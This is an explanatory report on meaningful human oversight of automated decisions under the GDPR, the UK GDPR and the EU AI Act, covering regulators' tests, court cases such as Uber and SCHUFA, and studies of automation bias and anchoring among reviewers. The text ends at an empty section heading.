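# Meaningful human oversight of AI decisions in data protection: the expertise, resources and independence of overseers

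## What human oversight of an automated decision is

Human oversight of an automated decision means that a person checks what a computer system decides, or proposes to decide, about somebody else. Organisations use such systems to assess benefit claims, loan applications, job candidates and patients. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom restricts decisions that a system makes alone and that have serious consequences for the person, and it relies on human oversight as a safeguard.

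Poland's public employment service used one of these systems between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories based on age, education, work history and similar data, and the category determined how much support each person received. Client advisers, the employees who dealt with job seekers, had the authority to override the category but were poorly placed to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when or how to override. The way the system presented its results made them hard to check against the individual case. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

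In data protection law, the job seeker is the data subject, the person whose data an organisation processes and about whom it decides. The employment service is the controller, which decides why and how to process the data and is legally responsible for the processing. The adviser is the overseer, whom many writers call the operator, reviewer or assessor. Automated decision-making (ADM) means reaching a decision about a person by technical means. It need not involve AI. The EDPS includes systems that run on predefined rules or ordinary programmed logic, so a formula that rejects every claimant above a certain income would qualify.

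The Polish algorithm used its data for profiling. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) divides profiling into two steps. An organisation infers a person's characteristics, typically from patterns in data, and then treats the person in light of them. Sorting people into groups is not profiling by itself. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, quote guidance from the EU's data protection authorities on a business that groups its customers by age or gender to get a statistical overview. That business is not profiling, because it neither predicts nor concludes anything about an individual.

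Many profiling systems supply a score or recommendation and leave the final decision to a person. These are called decision-support systems. For example, a bank may obtain a credit score for a mortgage applicant and have an employee weigh it together with the rest of the file. A solely automated decision is one in which no human has a meaningful part. The same software can lead to either. If the employee accepts every score without assessing it, which is known as rubber-stamping, the bank's lending decisions are effectively automated, even though the system is nominally there to support them. The EDPS therefore recommends a presumption of automation wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation should oversee the system as though it were operating alone.

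### Monitoring, evaluating and intervening

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person in monitoring how the system operates, evaluating its decisions and intervening where necessary. Under its later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, the person may intervene by overriding an output, disregarding it or suspending the system.

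Monitoring is the easiest of these to arrange, but monitoring alone does not correct a wrong decision. Suppose the Polish algorithm put an experienced welder in a category that gave him too little help. An adviser who only monitors sees that the system produced a category on time and without an error message. To find the mistake, she has to evaluate the decision by reading the file, comparing it with the category and forming her own opinion. To help the welder, she then has to change the category, and her change has to stand.

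*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about risk in general: someone who can only observe cannot prevent harm. The paper also rejects "pseudo-options", which only seem to let the overseer intervene, such as a broken stop button or a way to give input that the workplace ignores by default. The British exams regulator Ofqual came close to this in 2020, when it used an algorithm to standardise school grades. It set up an external advisory group that, according to the EDPS, had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Intervening without evaluating the system's output is no better. Sterz and colleagues mention employees in badly designed jobs who overwrite outputs to feel needed.

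They are stricter than the EDPS about monitoring a system's performance. They treat it as an extra duty that an overseer may have, rather than as part of oversight. The EDPS cites them for its own definition, but puts monitoring first. The difference matters little where the overseer also evaluates and intervenes. If an organisation only pays someone to watch a dashboard and reports this as oversight, it does not meet either definition.

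The literature often describes oversight as "meaningful" or "effective", and the EDPS defines the two terms separately. Oversight is meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality. The person must have the power and position to monitor the system in substance. Oversight is effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. Both definitions include better decisions, but "meaningful" mainly describes the overseer's role and "effective" the results. For example, a diligent adviser with full authority could still miss most of an algorithm's errors if they were subtle enough. Sterz and colleagues use the words as synonyms. Lawyers use "meaningful" more narrowly, for the threshold a human contribution must reach before a decision stops counting as solely automated.

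### Before the decision, after it, or over the whole system

A controller can place human oversight at different points in a decision process. Lazcoz and de Hert describe three arrangements, using examples from a 2020 European Commission White Paper. An authority may let only a person reject a claim for social security benefits, so the system's output has no effect until someone has reviewed it. A card issuer may let its system refuse an application at once and offer human review afterwards to applicants who ask. Or a person may supervise the system while it runs, with the power to halt it, as with the stop button in a driverless car. These arrangements are usually called human "in the loop", "out of the loop" and "on the loop" respectively. The labels cause confusion because some writers use "out of the loop" for a system with no human involvement.

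Only review before the decision takes effect lets a person look at each case in time to prevent harm, and the EDPS considers oversight at this stage potentially the most consequential. It also takes a lot of staff time, because someone has to read every file, and organisations usually automate to go faster.

Review on request costs less and lets the reviewer consider whatever the data subject wants to add, but it reaches only the people who complain. Lazcoz and de Hert discuss an objection by the computing researcher Reuben Binns that people have unequal resources for contesting decisions, and that reviewers will see the applicants whom the system wrongly refused but miss those it wrongly approved, who have no reason to object.

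Oversight of the system as a whole can catch faults that are hard to see in any single file, such as a much higher refusal rate for one group than for another. The EDPS checklist includes a formal power for operators to halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, and audits of a sample of decision logs (10%, for example). These audits take place after the decisions are made, though, and don't directly help a person whose file is not in the sample. A controller that is serious about errors will probably want more than one of these arrangements.

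### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

Early data protection statutes, such as that of the German state of Hesse, contained nothing on automated decisions. Rules on such decisions entered the law in France. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces them to the scandal over SAFARI, a government project to bring together all the data the state held on each citizen under a single identifier. A bill of 1976 covered courts and public administration, and parliament extended it to private organisations. Under the Act of 1978, no administrative or private decision that assessed a person's behaviour could be based solely on an automated profile. Judges could not base a decision on such a profile even in part, which also ruled out decision-support systems.

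The French legislators were thinking mostly about the future. They had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", though they admitted that human decisions are fallible too.

Both the rule and the worry passed into European law. When the European Commission proposed a data protection directive in 1990, it argued that people lose influence over important decisions if institutions base them solely on a person's "data shadow". In 1992 it added that sophisticated software makes results seem objective, and that a human decision-maker may give them too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

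Article 15 of the resulting Directive 95/46/EC, adopted in 1995, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of their personal aspects, with exceptions for certain contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Bygrave saw early on that the article's scope would depend on the word "solely". Read strictly, the article would cover no decisions at all, because people write the programs. He proposed that it should cover any decision over which no person exercises real influence, including one formally made in an employee's name that nobody actively assessed. Rubber-stamping was thus a known problem by 2000. The article had little effect; Lazcoz and de Hert report that it was easy to circumvent and that authorities rarely enforced it.

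Its successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and which has applied since 2018. The European Parliament's 2014 draft, which Djeffal reprints, would have gone further and forbidden profiling with significant effects if it rested "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The final compromise kept only "solely", so a great deal depends on what the human in the process actually does. In the British version of the GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

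### What an overseer needs

The Polish advisers had too little training, too little time and usable information, and in some offices no freedom to disagree. An overseer needs expertise, resources and independence. Expertise means knowing enough about the field and the system to judge the decision. Resources are the time, information and technical means to change it. Independence is the freedom to depart from the system's output, and from what the employer would prefer, without suffering for it. The EDPS checklist covers all three, with items that include a competency matrix for every role that deals with critical systems, a maximum workload per shift, and authority to stop the system without risk of reprisal.

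Sterz and colleagues assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs to do that reliably. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She must have epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what effects they would have. She must have self-control, so that she can decide on any available course of action and carry it through. A severely sleep-deprived person lacks it, as does someone whose task is too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. Finally, she must have fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

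Expertise, resources and independence are mostly things a controller can hire, buy or grant, whereas the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues describe the overseer herself at the moment of decision. The table shows how expertise, resources and independence support those conditions. Most of the links appear in Sterz and colleagues' discussion of what helps and hinders oversight, though they say the mapping still needs considerable empirical research.

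| Condition of the overseer | Help from expertise | Help from resources | Help from independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Knowing how to intervene | A working override, and time to use it | Managers who let overrides stand |
| Epistemic access | Recognising a wrong output | Information about the case and the system, and time to study it | An opinion formed before seeing the output |
| Self-control | Noticing one's own lapses of attention | A workload that does not exhaust | Freedom to act on one's judgment |
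| Fitting intentions | Understanding what the role is for | Little direct help | No targets or second role that pull the other way |

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their four conditions. They reason that a competent person is more likely to acquire the necessary knowledge and to use her power well, so competence helps a person meet the conditions and is not a further one. The EDPS adopts their list but replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. This loses part of the original meaning, because an adviser at the end of a double shift may have agency in that sense and still be too tired to notice a problem.

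On a common philosophical view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this view, if a manager forbids overrides, the adviser is not morally responsible for the wrong categories she lets through, even if her name is on them. Legal responsibility is a separate matter, and data protection law places it on the controller. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with this view. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The results concern people's feelings rather than their actual knowledge, but they suggest that an employer who takes away an overseer's power to decide may also weaken the overseer's sense of understanding the situation.

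The claim that the scheme's conditions add up to effective oversight is close to true by definition, because knowledge is "sufficient" when it is enough to achieve the aim and intentions are "fitting" when they suit the role. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by saying that different settings need different things, but they don't say how much is enough in any of them. The scheme is therefore less useful as a theory than as a way to work out why a particular overseer failed.

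An overseer with expertise, resources and independence may still have bad intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admission system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person may be fully qualified, with ample time and complete freedom to decide, and that freedom makes matters worse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of overseers' jobs, accepts that designers may not be able to prevent this, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. For decisions with legal or other serious effects, the EDPS checklist proposes that more than one person review the case independently.

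## When the law counts a human's part in a decision as meaningful

EU and British law both make their special rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person had a meaningful part in the decision. The consequences differ between the two, and neither defines how much the person has to do. The GDPR does not use the word "meaningful" for a human's part in a decision, so regulators and courts have had to work out the standard.

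### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to face a decision that rests on automated processing alone, with or without profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A website's refusal of a credit application within seconds meets these conditions because the refusal is a decision, no employee took part in it, and Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a significant effect.

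In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised the government on software that selects tax returns for manual checks. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), it interprets "decision" broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. It argues that on a narrower reading, a computer could cause serious consequences for people without making a "decision", which would leave them without any protection.

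The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, defines automated decision-making (ADM) a little more narrowly than the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). According to the ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision involves some evaluation or analysis of personal information, and a system that applies a simple rule that a human has set does not make one. The ICO's example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards it will accept. A formula that rejects every benefit claimant above a fixed income might therefore fall outside the British rules, although the EDPS would call it ADM.

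The article also requires the decision to have a certain kind of effect, which narrows it further. A legal effect changes a person's legal position, as a tax assessment, a fine or a refused permit does. For other effects, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens follows the EU authorities' joint guidelines and considers whether the decision could considerably affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. It adds that the test is the potential effect of that kind of decision, whether or not a particular person suffered, and that a favourable decision can also qualify.

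Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU authorities read it as a prohibition, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites the Court of Justice of the European Union for the same view. A controller therefore has to examine its own decisions before anyone invokes the right or complains.

The prohibition on solely automated decisions does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Rijo explains that decisions using sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest.

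A law that authorises automated decisions must also protect the people they affect. The Dutch statute lifts the prohibition on such decisions when public bodies make them without profiling, but it leaves the protective measures to those bodies. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers this insufficient and believes the decisions are lawful only if other legislation provides suitable measures, which the general statute on administrative law can often do if officials apply it well.

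Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This intervention comes after the decision and only on request, so offering it does not make the original decision less automated. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software decides in real time whether to raise a customer's credit limit. Nobody looks at the case unless the customer challenges the outcome, so the ICO concludes that the decision lacks meaningful human involvement.

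To challenge a decision, people need to know how the system reached it. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that controllers must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, a controller that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the competent authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

### The regulators' test

The fullest official account of "solely" is in WP251, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The guidelines first define the word literally, as meaning that no human takes part in the decision, but add that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decisions are still solely automated.

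For a person's part in a decision to count, the controller must ensure that the oversight is meaningful and more than a token gesture. The overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In one example the authorities give of involvement that counts, a person reviews what is in effect a system's recommendation and takes other factors into account before making the final decision.

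The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) quotes this test and turns it into a checklist. Its *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* starts with the person's authority to change the decision. For example, a prison officer may handle a parole applicant's file that includes an algorithm's prediction that the applicant will reoffend. The officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so the officer's involvement does not make the process any less automated. The paper then covers the person's ability to evaluate the decision. Only a health professional in the relevant specialty can make an informed challenge to an automated diagnosis.

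The AEPD goes beyond WP251 on independence and resources. It asks whether anyone pressures the overseer not to dispute decisions, whether the employer limits how many she may dispute, and whether she is harmed for disputing them. She also needs a procedure that lets her step in before the decision takes effect, the information and software to study the case, and enough time for every decision. Someone checking 100 reports of 100 pages each day would have to read about 21 pages a minute, and an employer that sets such a workload cannot expect a regulator to accept the checks as meaningful.

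WP251 is less clear about an overseer who could change decisions but never does. Suppose a loan officer reads every file carefully and agrees with the system each time because it is right. She has authority and competence and considers the data, yet the results would be the same without her. The guidelines do not count involvement "without any actual influence on the result", which on a strict reading would exclude hers. The better reading is probably that her involvement counts if she would have changed a wrong decision. That is hard to prove from results alone, so controllers need other evidence of what their overseers do. WP251 tells them to record the degree and stage of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

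### Uber's symbolic reviews

Uber argued before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its removals of drivers from its platform were not solely automated, because employees on its risk team had reviewed them. The court rejected this argument on 4 April 2023. According to Eurofound's case summary, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court found on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act.

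Uber could show that people were involved in the process, but not that they had a real influence on whether a driver kept his work, which it had to prove to take the dismissals outside Article 22. A company in the same position today would need to show what its reviewers looked at, what they were free to decide, and preferably some cases where they disagreed with the software.

The effects on drivers were serious enough to meet the legal threshold. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes in its reading of the Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, that some automated decisions affected how much work drivers received and therefore their income. Others involved serious accusations that could lead to a report to the licensing authority or the loss of a taxi licence. It also mattered that the decisions came one after another, each with financial consequences.

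The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions. In October 2023 it ruled that Uber had not complied, and Eurofound reports penalty payments of €584,000, with another €4,000 for each further day. This order concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom, and is separate from the €825 million fine Uber received in 2026 over automated decisions.

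### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Uber ran the software and employed the reviewers, but in other cases one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

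The Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes "draws strongly" to mean that the bank follows the score in nearly every case, so the score in effect settles whether the applicant gets credit.

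The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank usually does not know how the agency calculates its scores. The agency knows, but could reply that it had not made a decision. Treating the score as the decision puts the duties on the agency, which can fulfil them.

A credit agency's legal position therefore depends on how a bank uses its score. The score is an automated decision if the bank's employees follow it almost automatically, but only one piece of information if they weigh it against the rest of the file. The agency cannot easily tell which they do. The court did not say what share of cases makes reliance "strong", and a bank could follow a score 95% of the time either because its staff do not think or because the score is good. Under the ruling, an employee's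 final signature may not make the bank's decision a human one if the score has already determined the outcome.

### People who drop out before anyone looks

Many decision processes have several stages. For example, a company with 1,000 job applicants may let software rank them, pass the top 50 to a recruiter and reject the rest. If the recruiter is well trained, has plenty of time and feels free to ignore the ranking, her part in those 50 decisions is meaningful, but she never reviews the other 950 applicants.

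In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale analysed decision processes with several stages, which they called multi-stage profiling. They pointed out that a process can have adequate human input in general while decisions about some people are still automated. It may be unclear which stage contains the decision, and an effect may be significant for some people and trivial for others. An early automated stage can also rule out results that a person at a later stage would have preferred. Binns and Veale warned that focusing on the final step can hide the importance of the earlier ones, and they doubted that courts or regulators could find rules that would be clear and consistent in realistic cases.

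The recruitment example is one of the easier ones. Rejection is a decision about each of the 950 applicants, it affects their chances of work, and nobody reviewed it. Carefully reading the other 50 files does not count as reviewing these rejections. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions online recruiting without human intervention. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) describes ICO research on recruitment tools which found that many employers were probably taking solely automated decisions, and that several did not know or did not acknowledge it.

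A stage that selects people for scrutiny is harder to classify. In the Dutch tax case, software flags some returns for an official to check and lets the others through. The software profiles everybody because, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens observes, marking 1% of applications as high-risk also gives the other 99% a low-risk profile. But the flag does not change anyone's tax bill. The official who checks a flagged return decides what the taxpayer owes, so that decision is not solely automated. The returns that pass do receive an automatic assessment, but Dutch law permits this, and the amount does not depend on the profile.

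The flag itself can still do harm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that people are not significantly affected by the extra time and effort of an ordinary check, or by a greater chance that an error in their return is found. It takes a different view when a flag raises the risk of serious consequences, has lasting or recurring effects, or affects people in another setting. If an authority automatically stores the flags or shares them for other uses, without meaningful human intervention, this will quickly count as a significant effect, and the authority needs specific legislation to do it.

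The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also requires the official who receives the flagged cases to understand the selection rule or algorithm and how it shapes the final decision. Otherwise she cannot judge whether this taxpayer should have been selected, and may treat the flag as evidence against him. The controller must also be able to explain the selection, so that the taxpayer can defend himself in court.

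### The British version since February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

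The larger change is that British controllers may now take most significant decisions by machine alone if safeguards are in place. Article 22B keeps a restriction for sensitive data. It also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes for which a controller need not weigh its own interests against those of the people affected.

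When an automated decision is allowed, Article 22C requires the controller to inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A controller that fabricates a human reviewer may be trying to get round a prohibition in the EU, but in Britain it is more likely to be avoiding these four duties. In either case, the people affected won't be told that a machine decided, so they have no reason to ask for human intervention.

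Article 22C does not expressly require human intervention on request to be meaningful. Arnold & Porter describe it as a right to meaningful human review, which is a reasonable view of its purpose, but the word "meaningful" appears only in the definition of a solely automated decision. Ministers could settle the point by regulation. The Act is more explicit about the police and other law enforcement bodies, which may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation but must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

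A much weaker test applies to the intelligence services. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The opportunity counts even if nobody uses it. If an official approved every output without reading it, the decisions would not be entirely automated, but her involvement would not be meaningful under Article 22A.

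### The ICO's five criteria

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published its draft view of what Article 22A requires. A person involved in a decision should:

- assess and review it at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
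- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is open-ended, and the ICO expects the person to apply it to every decision she makes about somebody. The ICO therefore rejects ad hoc spot checks. If a bank has a person review one automated refusal in ten, the law still treats the other nine as solely automated, though the sample may reveal a fault in the system.

The human reviewer must also act before the controller applies the decision, while she can still change it. People who designed or built the system do not count, because they did their work before any particular case arose, and neither does an employee who only enters the data. Similarly, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens places the human between the system's decision and its consequences for the person affected, not between the application and the decision.

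The training requirement goes further than WP251, which mentions only competence. The draft may be less demanding than WP251 about which data the overseer should consider. Under WP251, the overseer should look at all the relevant data, and in its example of genuine involvement a person considers factors beyond the recommendation. The ICO mentions the data and factors "on which the decision was based". A recruiter who read this literally could study everything the software had used and never ask what it had left out, such as the illness that explains a gap in an applicant's work history.

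One of the draft's examples also sets a low standard. An employer's clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. It does not say whether the manager asked why the employee was late, or had ever declined to issue a warning. A manager who signed every warning the system prompted would produce much the same records, although the ICO tells organisations to record how the human was involved.

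The 2026 draft narrows another example. In an older version, which the AEPD quotes, software sets a factory worker's pay directly from data on his productivity. In the new version, the software predicts his productivity and bases his pay on its evaluations. The change fits the ICO's view that merely applying a fixed rule is not a decision, and suggests that employers with simple pay formulas may have less to worry about than before.

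The draft may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in August Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance that summer. But the ICO still described its guidance on AI and ADM as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice, which Arnold & Porter do not expect to take effect before 2027. The code will carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

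### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 and its British successors apply only when the human part in a decision is too small to count as meaningful. But the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, including systems that only advise a person. It divides the work of oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it and will often be the controller in data protection law.

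Article 14 obliges the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. It must also let them disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The support requirement is a useful addition to the tests in data protection law, which barely cover the employer's duties to the overseer, but the Act does not specify how much time or help the overseer must get.

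A deployer can comply with Article 26(2) and still fall under Article 22. For example, a lender might give a well-trained employee authority to watch its credit software and halt it if something goes wrong. This may be proper oversight of a high-risk system, but if nobody reviews the individual applications, every refusal is still solely automated and the lender needs one of the three exceptions. A lender can also fall outside Article 22 and still breach Article 26(2) if an employee considers each application carefully but the lender has never trained her to use the system.

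These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028, as Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, reports. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant in the EU who wants to know whether a person really considered her application will have to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

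### The proposal to reword Article 22

Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the article would list the circumstances in which controllers may take automated decisions, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. A decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal replaces a prohibition with a permission.

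The change to the contract exception matters more in practice. People decided on loans long before banks had scoring software, so a bank may struggle to show that a decision by software alone is necessary. Under the proposal, the fact that an employee could make the decision would no longer count against the bank. More controllers could then leave the decision to software and offer human review afterwards to those who ask.

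The member states have resisted the new form of the article but accepted much of this change. In April 2026 the Council Presidency, which chairs the governments' negotiations, proposed a compromise that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions, according to the Council of the EU's note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But Recital 38, which guides the interpretation of the article, would still allow a decision to count as necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to take it. The May version of the text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps a small limit from the Commission's proposal, under which a controller that can choose between several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one. This limit covers only the choice between automated solutions, so it gives the controller no reason to prefer a human decision-maker.

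EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament also has a position, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Two parliamentary committees had published a joint draft report in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes to the GDPR as planned (topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*). Article 22 therefore still applied in its original wording at the start of December 2026.

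### What each text asks of the overseer

The table compares the texts on the expertise, resources and independence an overseer needs. Most of them require the overseer to have authority to change a decision. That authority is only part of independence, and the Polish advisers had it too. Only the AEPD, in non-binding advice, asks directly about pressure and reprisals.

| Text | Expertise | Resources | Independence |
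|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| WP251 guidelines | Competence to change the decision | All relevant data | Authority to change the decision |
| AEPD advice | Ability to evaluate the decision and the system in context | Information, tools, a workable procedure and time for each decision | Authority, and no pressure or penalty for disputing a decision |
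| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| ICO draft guidance | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Relevant data and factors, and review while the outcome can still change | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 (provider) | A design that lets overseers understand the system, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Suitable interface tools and a way to stop the system | The ability to disregard or reverse an output |
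| AI Act, Article 26(2) (deployer) | Necessary competence and training | Necessary support | Necessary authority |

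## Why watching an AI system is not enough to catch its errors

The legal tests concern whether an overseer has the competence, authority and data to change a decision. A person with all of these often still fails to notice when the system is wrong, which the tests don't account for. Researchers have found several ways in which conscientious people miss a machine's errors. They have also found that people sometimes reject a machine's correct advice.

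### Automation bias

Automation bias, or giving a machine's output too much weight, causes errors of commission, such as signing an unjustified loan refusal because the software recommended it, and errors of omission, such as missing a forged payslip because the fraud filter did not flag it.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher graded a piece of student work in their own subject, with a checklist showing which parts of the answer were correct. They also saw an earlier score of five out of ten, which was always wrong, because the work deserved either an eight or a two. Some teachers believed the score came from an AI system, and others believed it came from a human colleague. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*,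 reports that when the score was too low, teachers' final grades were 22% further from the correct grade if they thought an AI had given the score. When the score was too high, its supposed source made no difference.

Overall, the teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most did not want to use it. But a harsh score seems to have made the AI look rigorous. This is a problem for data subjects, because harsh errors are the ones that hurt them. The experiment covered a single grading task, so it cannot show whether teachers would learn to distrust the AI's low scores after seeing many.

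Automation bias may be weaker in real work than many experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. But experts can also show the bias. The Greek teachers did so on a familiar task, and the EDPS cites an experiment in which radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

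The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and also when they viewed AI favourably.

### Anchoring on the system's figure

An overseer may study a case properly and still end up too close to the system's answer because of anchoring, which means giving information too much weight because one saw it early. Suppose a pathologist would estimate that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, but sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 28%. She moved 8 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so she gave its advice a weight of 0.4.

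In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight 28 pathology experts gave to an AI's predictions. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI prediction on the screen. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the experts' earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions 0.44.

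Giving an adviser about half the weight is reasonable if the adviser is as good as the person being advised, and the experts' average error fell with the AI's help. But they also moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, although by less. The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, because no group repeated the task without AI. A fresh estimate would have agreed with the AI to some extent anyway, since both depend on the same image.

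Some of the changes could have mattered to patients. A sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so an estimate on the wrong side of that line can lead to a misleading test. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert whose own estimate was on the correct side switched to the wrong side in agreement with the AI, while in 29 the AI's estimate was correct and the expert switched to the correct side. A hospital that looked only at the average error would have seen an improvement and missed the 38 changes for the worse.

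### When errors are rare

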